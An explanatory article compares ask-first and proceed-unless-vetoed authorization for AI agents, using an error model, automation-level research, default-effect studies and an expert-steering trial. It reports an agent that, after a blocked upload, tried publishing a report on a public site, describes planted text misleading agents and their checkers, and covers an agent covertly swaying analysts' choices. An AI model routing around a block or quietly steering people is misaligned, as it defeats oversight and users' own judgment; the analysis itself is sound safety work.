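# Ask first or proceed unless stopped: authorization defaults for autonomous AI agents

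## What the two defaults are

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. The user explicitly asked for some of these actions, only implied others, and would have forbidden a few if the subject had come up. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to decide when it may act alone and when a person gets a say first, including what happens if the person says nothing.

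Under an *ask-first* rule, the agent takes an action only after a person approves it. Under a *proceed-unless-vetoed* rule, the agent announces the action and takes it unless a person objects in time. If nobody responds, the agent acts only under the second rule. The *veto window* is the time between the announcement and the action. The *reviewer* is the person who can approve or stop the action, often the user, but it may be a colleague or an administrator.

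Ask-first is easy to find in ordinary software. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes a to-do app that adds a confirmation step to any automation that would delete or archive things in bulk. The automation asks, for example, whether to delete twelve completed tasks, and waits for the answer. Temporal, which makes software for long-running processes, documents an agent that can wait days or indefinitely for approval and cancels the action if the person refuses or a time limit runs out. Coding agents such as Devin and Jules also have timed approvals, but theirs let the work go ahead when time runs out, so a time limit alone doesn't determine which default applies.

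### A duplicate subscription

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through a year of card statements and cut waste. The agent finds two charges of $10 a month from the same photo-storage company, under two email addresses, and wants to cancel the older account. In its message, the agent gives the reason and the saving, and mentions in the last line that the company erases an account's files thirty days after cancellation. The agent can't tell whether the older account is empty or holds the only copy of ten years of family photographs.

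If the user reads the message and checks the old account, both defaults lead to the same result. Under ask-first, the agent sends the message and leaves the account alone until the user answers. A user who finds the account empty approves, and the agent cancels. A user who finds the photographs refuses. Under proceed-unless-vetoed, the agent sends the same message with a one-day deadline. A user who finds the photographs objects, and the agent drops the plan. A user who finds nothing can reply or let the day run out, and the agent cancels. The defaults differ here only in which user has to reply, the one who agrees under ask-first or the one who disagrees under proceed-unless-vetoed.

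Now suppose the user answers without reading. Under ask-first, the user taps "approve" in a queue at the supermarket and the agent cancels at once. Under proceed-unless-vetoed, the user types "ok" or swipes the notice away, and the agent cancels when the day is up. If the photographs were in the account, both rules have produced a *missed harm*, a harmful action that runs because nobody stopped it. Ask-first has a record of consent to show for it and nothing else. (A reflexive "no" to a truly empty account would be the opposite mistake, again under either rule.)

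Two habits make people likely to answer requests without reading them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single request to a coding agent to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

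The third user doesn't answer, perhaps because the message went to a spam folder. Under ask-first, the agent does nothing. If the account held the photographs, they are safe. If it was empty, the user keeps paying $10 a month. This is a *blocked good action*, a useful action that someone refuses or that never runs because nobody answered. Under proceed-unless-vetoed, the agent cancels after a day, and the user either saves the money or has thirty days to save the photographs and doesn't know it.

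If the message and the account are the same, the two rules lead to different actions only when the user doesn't reply. Silence is an awkward basis for a rule because the agent can infer so little from it. The agent can't distinguish a user who read the notice and agreed from one who never saw it, so under proceed-unless-vetoed it acts in both cases. Under ask-first, it wrongly holds back when a user meant to say yes but forgot.

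How much harm a wrong guess does depends largely on *reversibility*, meaning how completely and easily somebody can undo the action. A user can restart a cancelled music subscription in a minute, but can recover the photo account only within thirty days. If the user had asked only for a list of subscriptions, cancelling one because a message went unanswered would also be *overreach*, an action beyond what the request authorized.

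### Other ways to authorize an action

An agent could also cancel the account immediately and report it afterwards. Under this *act-and-notify* arrangement, a person can only undo the action, not prevent it. As with proceed-unless-vetoed, the agent sends a notice but doesn't need a reply. Sam B., in the help pages of the automation company Magical, recommends a version of this where speed matters and mistakes are recoverable. The suggested test is whether catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough. For the photo account it would be, provided the user reads the report. A user away for six weeks would return to an empty account under either arrangement.

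With a *standing rule*, the user decides in advance, for a whole class of actions, whether to allow them, forbid them or have the agent ask each time. One such rule might be: "Cancel anything under $15 a month, but never touch an account that stores files." For actions that are allowed or forbidden, the agent doesn't have to announce anything or interpret the user's silence. But the user has to foresee the classes. Someone who wrote only the first half of that rule would have approved the loss of the photographs months before it happened. Standing rules are about as common as approval prompts. Of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while running and 14 let users specify policies in advance.

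The other possibility is to replace the human reviewer with a second model. This *automated reviewer* allows or blocks the agent's actions and always answers within seconds, which largely removes the problem of silence. Its answers can still be unreliable, but for different reasons than a person's. Wang and colleagues point out that text an attacker plants in a web page or an email to mislead the agent may also mislead the model that checks it. They add that the checker lacks facts that only the user has. However carefully it read the message, a second model could not tell whose photographs those are unless it could open the account and recognise what they meant to the user. Automated review can still be combined with either default, by settling the clear cases and passing the doubtful ones to a person. Somebody must then decide what the agent should do if that person doesn't answer.

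### Levels of automation

Engineers drew the distinction decades before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and proposed a scale of ten levels running from full human control to full automation. Later authors mostly work from simplified wordings. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces one that Sheridan published in 1992, which comes to this:

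1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists the possible actions.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and always tells the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the human only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

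Ask-first is level 5, proceed-unless-vetoed is level 6 and act-and-notify is level 7. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes a person's inaction from refusal to permission, though the scale shows it as a single step, like the move from several suggestions to one.

*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) kept the same three levels in a shorter version for pilots and air traffic controllers. People in aviation had argued for years about whether operators should stay "in the loop", and Sheridan objected that they treated this as a yes-or-no question when the real choice was among levels. Sheridan also doubted that a controller suddenly alerted by the automation would have time to drop other work, understand the situation, decide and get a message to the aircraft. The same doubt applies to any veto window, which may give a person enough time to click but not enough to think.

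A single level of automation proved too coarse for a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can pick a different level for each. The subscription agent could read statements and spot duplicates without supervision, choose which account to drop, and still need approval to cancel it. Much of what people want from an agent lies in the first two functions, where a mistake usually does little harm, so a strict rule about carrying out actions limits the agent's usefulness less than it might seem to.

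Aviation has tended to keep that last function low on the scale. Inagaki puts the airliner collision-avoidance system at level 4 because it tells the pilots to climb, and they are expected to start within five seconds, but it cannot move the aircraft itself. Inagaki also gives a case for more automation. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a warning that they were about to hit terrain, but they had left the speed brake extended from an earlier descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brake automatically could have saved them, since it's hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the speed brake together. There was no time for a request or a veto window, and the argument for acting without either depends on how little doubt there was about what the pilots wanted.

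The aviation terms for the two defaults are *management by consent* and *management by exception*. Under management by consent, for example, the Airbus A320 will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. Modern flight management systems otherwise work largely by exception, and can fly an entire route as programmed unless the pilots intervene. Management by exception only loosely matches proceed-unless-vetoed, because it doesn't require the system to announce each action or pause before it. An agent that cancelled the account without announcing it, but let the user interrupt at any time, would be managed by exception even though it offered no veto window.

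Consent also has a weakness, because the person giving it may not know what they are agreeing to. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had thirty Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents to test how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affect a pilot's ability to make an informed decision about what the machine proposes. The user in the supermarket queue has the same problem, though the stakes are lower.

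*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. The paper puts the two on separate axes and argues for designs that are high on both. This criticism seems at least partly right. The level determines what happens if the user doesn't respond, but not how much attention the user can give each decision. A user at level 6 with a week to veto an easily reversed cancellation may well have more real control than a user at level 5 who faces fifty prompts a day.

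### Enforced rules and instructed rules

Both defaults assume that the agent will wait. A user might type "always ask me before you cancel anything" at the start of a task. The model will probably follow this instruction, but it may decide that moving the account to a free plan doesn't count as cancelling, or it may open an email with planted instructions to go ahead. Wang and colleagues say that policies in plain language amount to self-compliance, "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave."

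The alternative is to have ordinary software check each action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule makes the program stop for confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Claude Code enforces these rules itself rather than relying on the model, so instructions in the user's prompt or in the project's CLAUDE.md file affect only what the model tries to do. According to Anthropic, a deny rule that names a whole tool also hides that tool from the model in nearly every case. Developers can add scripts to check tool calls, but deny and ask rules still apply when a script approves a call.

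Enforcement also happens at different levels. University of Vermont guidance for staff and students distinguishes permission rules, which run inside the Claude Code program, from the sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system imposes on the agent's commands and every process they start. The sandbox's limits apply whatever a command does, but they don't cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, so each mechanism leaves a gap that the other has to fill. Users can't lift a deny rule that an administrator has set, but they can widen what the sandbox lets commands read. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask. The two defaults concern only when it must ask, and an agent without the login for the storage account can't cancel that account under any rule.

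Enforced rules are blunt, however. Software can stop every call to a "cancel subscription" tool, but it can't distinguish a redundant account from a valuable one. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how the project works, and matching the command against a list of forbidden ones won't show this. Instructions are therefore still needed to shape what the agent proposes, while the software guarantees that certain kinds of proposals wait for approval.

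A veto window, like an approval requirement, has to be enforced outside the model. If the model is only instructed to wait a day before cancelling, nothing outside it prevents an early cancellation. If a separate scheduler holds the request until the day is over, an objection made in time will stop the cancellation, even if the model has since concluded that the account is empty.

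## How each default changes the number and kind of errors

A scheduler can guarantee that an agent waits, but how many mistakes get through still depends on whether the reviewer reads carefully, clicks without reading or never turns up. A small model makes it possible to count the mistakes under each default.

### The model

Suppose an agent proposes many actions of one kind, and each is harmful with probability p. If it runs, a harmful action does harm H and a good one produces benefit B. An action that doesn't run produces neither harm nor benefit.

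Under ask-first, the reviewer reads a request with probability a, never answers it with probability n, and approves it unread the rest of the time. Under proceed-unless-vetoed, the reviewer reads the notice before the veto window closes with probability v. Under either rule, a reviewer who reads the request or notice stops a harmful action with probability d (for detection) and a good one with probability f (for false alarm).

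Under ask-first, a harmful action runs if the reviewer approves it without reading it (probability 1 − a − n) or reads it and misses the harm (probability a(1 − d)), for a total probability of 1 − n − ad. Under proceed-unless-vetoed, it runs unless the reviewer reads it in time and sees the harm, so the probability is 1 − vd. The same formulas apply to good actions, with f in place of d.

| Share that runs | Ask-first | Proceed-unless-vetoed |
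|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1 − n − ad | 1 − vd |
| Good actions | 1 − n − af | 1 − vf |

The average value of a proposed action is (1 − p)B times the share of good actions that run, minus pH times the share of harmful ones that run. Subtracting the value under ask-first from the value under proceed-unless-vetoed gives

(1 − p)B[n + (a − v)f] − pH[n + (a − v)d] + s

where s is the interruption and delay that proceeding saves per action, in the same units as B and H. If the total is positive, proceeding is better. The first term is the value of the extra good actions that run, and the second is the cost of the extra harmful ones.

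In both brackets, n has no multiplier, while a and v are multiplied by f or d. Unanswered requests block good and harmful actions at the same rate, because someone has to read a request to tell which kind it is.

Suppose the reviewer is as likely to read a notice in time as to read a request, so that a = v. The expression then simplifies to n[(1 − p)B − pH] + s, which doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill. If the reviewer also answers every request, n is zero and only s remains, so proceeding is better whenever it saves any time or trouble. If some requests go unanswered and s is zero, proceeding is better when (1 − p)B is larger than pH. The same test applies to an agent with no reviewer, because the two defaults now differ only on actions the reviewer doesn't respond to.

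In the photo-storage example, cancelling the older account saves $120 a year. If there is a 1% chance that the account holds the only copy of the photographs, the break-even loss, counting one year's saving, is 99 times $120, or $11,880. A user who values ten years of family photographs at more than that should want the agent to ask first and to treat silence as a no.

### What extra reading is worth

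In practice a is probably larger than v, because a request needs some response and a notice doesn't. Asking would then stop more harmful actions, but the extra reading would also stop some good ones, so it is worthwhile only if pHd is larger than (1 − p)Bf. When harmful actions are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can outweigh a good detection rate.

A browser game gives rough values of d and f for alert readers. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught 66% of the threats, so d was about two thirds. Players missed 12% of blatantly destructive commands but 35% of those that tried to access credentials and other files outside the task. They also blocked many safe commands, and refused one that cleared out old build files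 45% of the time. That was among the worst cases, so suppose that f is lower overall, at 0.2.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats. At that rate, a player who sees 1,000 commands catches 225 threats and blocks 132 safe commands, which seems reasonable. If only 1% were threats, the same player would catch between six and seven threats and block 198 safe commands. That is 30 safe commands blocked for each threat caught, so reading the commands would be worthwhile only if a harmful one did more than 30 times as much harm as a safe one did good.

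Real users refuse only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They block far fewer good actions than the players, who expected an attack every third command, and they probably catch far fewer harmful ones too.

### A reviewer at the keyboard

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer answers every request, so n = 0. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. That gives the product ad = 0.136 without separate figures for how many testers read the command and how many of those understood it. This example assumes that vd = 0.05.

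Most of the harmful actions run under both rules, 8.6 of the 10 under ask-first and 9.5 under proceed-unless-vetoed. Requiring a reviewer to approve every action therefore prevents roughly one more harmful action per thousand than letting actions run unreviewed unless the reviewer steps in.

The 3% refusal rate is an upper limit on af, because some of those refusals must have been correct. At that limit, ask-first blocks about 30 of the 990 good actions. If the reviewer's skill is the same under both rules, the ratio of vf to af equals the ratio of vd to ad, and proceed-unless-vetoed blocks about 11. Ignoring s, asking is then better if a harmful action does more than about 22 times as much harm as a good one does good. The threshold would be lower with fewer false alarms.

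Answering requests also takes time. If each answer takes 15 seconds longer than ignoring a notice, a thousand take more than four extra hours, so people spend nearly five hours for each additional harmful action they stop. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing the deletion of a customer database, but far too much to spend preventing a scratch file from being overwritten.

Only the 13.6% and the 3% are measurements, and the 13.6% comes from people working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The 1% share of harmful actions and vd are assumptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to measuring vd. It found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. But users most often interrupted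 to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stop, so 0.05 could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

Even the small advantage of asking may not last. After fifty or more prompts, the testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, ad equals the assumed vd, so 9.5 harmful actions run under either rule, and asking makes the user answer a thousand prompts without preventing any more of them.

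### A reviewer who is mostly away

Now suppose the user starts the agent on Friday evening and checks their phone twice before Monday. Under ask-first, the user leaves 90% of requests unanswered (n = 0.9) and reads the other 10% (a = 0.1), so they approve nothing unread. Under proceed-unless-vetoed, they read 2% of the notices in time to veto the action (v = 0.02). Under either default, the user stops half of the harmful actions they read about (d = 0.5) and 3% of the good ones (f = 0.03).

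| Of 10 harmful and 990 good actions | Ask-first | Proceed-unless-vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that run | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Good actions held up | about 894 | fewer than 1 |

Ask-first now lets through very few harmful actions, mainly because most requests go unanswered and the agent does little. Of the ten harmful actions, nine are held without review, and the reviewer has an even chance of stopping the tenth. The unanswered requests also leave 894 good actions waiting on Monday.

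Ignoring s, proceeding is better if the harm from a harmful action (H) is less than about 95 times the benefit of a good one (B). The ratio is surely below 95 for an agent that sorts downloaded files into folders, but it could well be higher for one that sends payments.

Above a second threshold, at about 192 times, the harm from the one in twenty harmful actions that still run under ask-first outweighs the benefit of all the good actions that run. Ask-first is still the better default, but the user would do better to forbid this kind of action until someone can supervise it properly.

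None of these inputs is a direct measurement. The value of f comes from the 3% refusal rate, and d is somewhat below what players managed in the game. The values of n, a and v only illustrate what "mostly away" might mean. The result hardly depends on the reviewer's skill. If the reviewer caught every harmful action they saw, the first threshold would move only from 95 to 91. The result depends much more on n, which whoever sets up an agent can estimate by counting the past requests that went unanswered.

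### What waiting costs

The term s has two parts, the reviewer's time and the delay to the work. The best available figures on both come from Anthropic, which uses agents far more heavily than most companies. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's own workforce and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This study excludes any wait longer than 30 minutes and assumes employees work 40 hours a week, according to the method quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

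Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports on a study which found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, specifies that the figure is for interactive sessions. The agent therefore works for 12 minutes in an average hour, and the same work would take a fifth of the time if there were no waits.

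Changing the default could save only part of those 48 minutes, because agents wait for many things besides permission. When Anthropic classified the reasons Claude Code stopped on its own, only 11% of the stops were for approval or confirmation. In 35% Claude was offering a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. A user's silence doesn't tell the agent which of two designs to use, so waits for a choice would continue under proceed-unless-vetoed unless the agent also picked an option itself. If stops of every kind last equally long, approvals account for about 5 of the 48 minutes.

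Even that is only a rough guess, since it leaves out prompts that the software forces on the agent. There should be few of those at Anthropic, where by August 2026 staff used Claude Code with an automated reviewer replacing most permission prompts by default. So the 80% figure seems to describe people who had already stopped approving most individual actions but whose agents still spent most of their time waiting for them.

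An idle agent isn't necessarily a problem either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An engineer with six agents may lose nothing when one of them waits ten minutes, because the other five are producing more than the engineer can check. Delay does matter when a deadline is close or the person has nothing else to do.

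Output is a more direct measure. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted Claude Code's automated reviewer opened about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. But the customers chose whether to adopt it, and keen users may have been more productive anyway. A pull request also isn't worth much until someone has checked it. The increase is therefore some evidence that removing prompts is useful, but it doesn't provide a value of s for the formula.

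The reviewer's time is easier to value, and there is clearly too little of it. Hochstein reports from the study that, at 250 words a minute, reading a week's agent output would take 12 hours for someone in marketing and communications, 43 for someone in finance and accounting, and 424 for someone in engineering or research. An engineer who did nothing else for 40 hours could read about 9% of it. Requests and notices are only a small part of the output, so a and v could be much higher than 9%, but time spent reading the rest leaves less for them.

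Proceed-unless-vetoed can also cause more delay than ask-first. A reviewer at the keyboard can approve an action in seconds under ask-first, but with a one-day veto window the same action waits a day unless the reviewer can end the window early. For an attentive reviewer, s may therefore be negative, and a long veto window both slows the work and provides only weak checking.

### Where the model breaks down

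The model treats an unanswered request as a lost action, but most requests can wait. A user who returns on Monday to 894 held-up actions can still approve them, and if they are as useful then as on Friday, the loss from ask-first is a weekend's delay rather than 894 times B. The user may also approve every pending request without reading it, and then most of the harmful actions still run, but later.

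For other actions, waiting can itself cause harm. If a server is filling up with data and the agent asks permission to free some space, the server may crash before anyone answers. We can partly fix the model by measuring B relative to doing nothing, so that preventing the crash counts as a benefit of acting. But a single value of B can't be right if the damage grows the longer the request goes unanswered.

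The formulas also give every harmful action the same chance of detection, even though mistakes tend to cluster. If an agent misreads the word "archive" and deletes ten folders, all ten deletions come from one error. A reviewer who notices the first deletion will stop the other nine, but one who finds it plausible will probably let all ten through. The average loss may be the same as for ten unrelated errors, but losing all ten folders is more likely, so the average understates the risk for someone who couldn't recover from that loss.

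People and automated checks can also miss the same things. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, and the testers had stopped 137 of those, or 15%. Of the 116 that it let through, the testers had stopped only 6, or 5%. The 5% figure is uncertain because there were so few cases, but the testers were apparently worse at spotting the commands that the software also missed. A value of d measured on all commands will therefore be too high for a person who sees only the commands that a filter has passed.

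The model also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to read good and harmful proposals. An agent that clearly marked its risky requests would raise a for the harmful ones without taking more of the reviewer's time. Agents apparently do this badly now. One engineer in the Anthropic study, whom Hochstein quotes, compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

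Finally, agents can try again after being stopped. When a reviewer refuses a good action, the agent may come back with a version that the reviewer accepts, so the loss from the refusal is smaller than B. An agent can also retry a harmful action in another form. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked that attempt. If the only check had been a person with a 13.6% chance of stopping each attempt, an agent that tried three different routes to the same harmful result would have succeeded at least once 99.7% of the time.

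## Why the option that needs no action tends to win

In the formulas, a reviewer who reads a proposal is equally likely to stop it under either default. That may be too simple, because a default can influence what people choose, as well as determine what happens when they don't choose. The *default effect* is people's tendency to end up with whichever option applies if they do nothing. Most research on it concerns decisions such as joining a pension plan or becoming an organ donor, which are rather different from reviewing an agent's commands.

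### Three proposed causes

Columbia Business School gives the example of a car-rental company that provides insurance unless the customer declines it. Many customers will end up insured, and psychologists have proposed three reasons why.

- **Effort.** Declining means noticing the charge, thinking about it and speaking up, while accepting takes nothing.
- **Implied recommendation.** Customers may assume that the company includes insurance because most drivers need it.
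- **Reference point.** People judge gains and losses from where they already stand, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. Giving up cover one already has therefore feels worse than never buying it.

If effort is the main cause, making it easy to decline should remove most of the default's effect. If customers are following a recommendation, the effect should depend on who set the default and whether customers trust them. If the default serves as a reference point, the effect should be strongest when people feel they already own something.

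### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors, and tried to take effort out of the choice by letting them change a preset answer with one mouse click. One group had to imagine moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up. A second group imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they opted out, and a third had to choose with no preset answer. Only 42% agreed to donate under opt-in, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% with no preset answer, so the opt-in default had apparently held back people who would have said yes to a direct question.

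Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Under opt-in laws, the share of people who counted as consenting ran from about 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. Under opt-out laws, it ran from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria. Persuasion did little to close the gap. The Netherlands, a country of 15.8 million, sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its consent rate didn't change.

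People often misread the figures in this comparison as the share of people "willing to donate". Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, criticises the behavioural scientist Dan Ariely for presenting them that way. In the opt-out countries, the figure counts everyone who hadn't objected, including people who had never heard of the law. A log kept under proceed-unless-vetoed would have the same flaw if it recorded every expired veto window as consent.

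The laws also changed donation much less than registration. When Johnson and Goldstein controlled for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, opt-out countries had 16.4 donors per million people and opt-in countries had 14.1, a difference of about 16%. One reason is that in most countries the family makes the final decision, whatever the register shows. *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement* (Healy, 2008) accepts the research on defaults but emphasises how countries organise the collection of organs more. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, also treats presumed consent as one factor among many and urges governments to invest in procurement.

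An active yes may also carry more weight than a presumed one. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England for 2010 to 2012, when hospitals recovered organs from brain-dead patients who had registered as donors 33 to 44 percentage points more often than from those who had not. Part of that gap probably exists because people who register may have relatives who are more willing to agree to donation.

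Defaults also affect retirement saving. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically in 1998. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up. But about three quarters of the automatically enrolled participants saved exactly the preset 3% of pay, although the company would have added 50 cents to each dollar they saved, up to 6% of pay. Few of the earlier employees had chosen 3%. The default brought many people into the plan, but it probably also led some to save less than they would have chosen to.

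Later work found that much of the gain is lost over time. Choi, Laibson, Cammarota and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine such plans and accounted for employees who change jobs, withdraw their savings when they leave or opt out of later increases. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income.

These corrections are less reassuring for agents. Default effects shrink between registration and donation because families and hospitals still have decisions to make, and between enrolment and retirement because savers have years to change course. When an agent's veto window closes, the software cancels the account immediately, and there is no comparable later chance to change the outcome. The large effect on registration is therefore probably a better guide to an agent's irreversible actions than the small effect on donation.

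### The size of the average effect

Averages across studies are harder to trust. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who end up with an option from half when they have to opt in to roughly three quarters when they have to opt out. Results varied widely between studies. The effect tended to be larger where the default worked as a recommendation or reference point, but the researchers did not find this where it worked by saving people effort.

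Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 publications on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of about 0.43. It also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results are more likely to be published. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš, Stanley and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a statistical correction for this bias, and the average fell to 0.04, close to zero.

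That title overstates the evidence against defaults. The average also covers reminders, labels and other weak measures. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive rather than negative. Maier and colleagues also noted that some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't. The pension result comes from a company's payroll records and is far too large for selective publication alone to explain. Still, the dispute is a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.68, particularly as a forecast for a setting that none of the 58 studies examined.

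### Which causes apply to a reviewer

A new employee makes a pension decision once, about their own money. A reviewer judges one proposal after another from an AI agent that has usually done the work and knows more about it. Doctors who fill in order forms with preset options are more like the reviewer, since they make such choices all day.

Effort clearly still matters, and it adds up over a day's requests. Which option is easiest depends on whether the reviewer is present. For a reviewer who is away, it is silence, whether that counts as a yes or a no. Under ask-first, a reviewer at the keyboard has to answer before the work can go on. Yes and no may each take one click, but after a no the reviewer has to explain what to do instead, or do it by hand. Approving therefore takes less effort, even though the formal default is refusal. The 3% refusal rate for Claude Code's prompts fits this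 account, but it would also fit an agent whose proposals were nearly always sensible.

Recommendations probably influence a reviewer more than they influence an organ donor. A donor has to guess what the state's default implies, whereas an agent that proposes an action openly recommends it and often gives reasons. Users may also draw conclusions from the rule itself. If an administrator lets a class of actions proceed after a day's notice, users may assume that someone has found those actions safe. They could likewise take an approval prompt as a warning to be careful, but not if it appears for every command.

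The reference point matters least. A developer has no attachment to the current state of a temporary folder and loses nothing if it changes. The user with two photo-storage accounts already owns the photographs, so loss aversion would make that user reluctant to cancel, but only if the user remembered what the account held, and it would do so under both rules. An agent's own work might also become a reference point. Someone who has watched an agent prepare a change for an hour may feel that refusing it wastes the hour. This is a guess, but the effect would favour approval.

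The older research applies best to an agent's settings. A user picks a permission mode or a standing rule once, for their own use, and then mostly forgets it, much as an employee does with a pension plan. So whoever chooses a coding agent's default setting will probably have more influence over how people supervise it than anyone who rewords its prompts.

### The Anthropic analyst trial

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that experts who hand work to an agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. A randomized trial from October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each specialist worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They estimated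 how much an advisory programme helped the farms, then recommended whether to roll it out or discontinue it.

The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield for the money spent on running the farm;
- adjust for differences in the farms' levels, or compare how their results changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences);
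- assess the programme for the cooperative's full membership, or only for the farms that enrolled;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

For each of these, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know about the coin flips.

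On the four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would still have chosen its option half the time, so the 86% includes choices the agent didn't influence. Participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently.

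Even among participants who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed. But in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant did, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, at 17 percentage points, which could easily be chance with only 50 participants (p = 0.069). The indirect effect may have been much larger. The researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations just from which way the agent leaned on the four earlier decisions, compared with 61% by always guessing the more popular recommendation. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, asking for approval only at the last step comes too late,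 because an agent that requests permission to send a report has already made most of the choices that determine what the report recommends, possibly without asking about any of them.

When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick adds that those who had always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else. Not mentioning the agent is partly innocent, because people asked to justify a method naturally give reasons without saying who suggested them. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded them or they merely went along.

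Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from this kind of influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but they relied on those prices as heavily as students did. They also largely denied doing so, whereas the students admitted it.

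The trial was limited to one task with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent might not do so firmly. But the agent had leanings even without such instructions, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. A shared leaning may be worse than random ones in one respect, because it moves many analysts in the same direction instead of canceling out across them.

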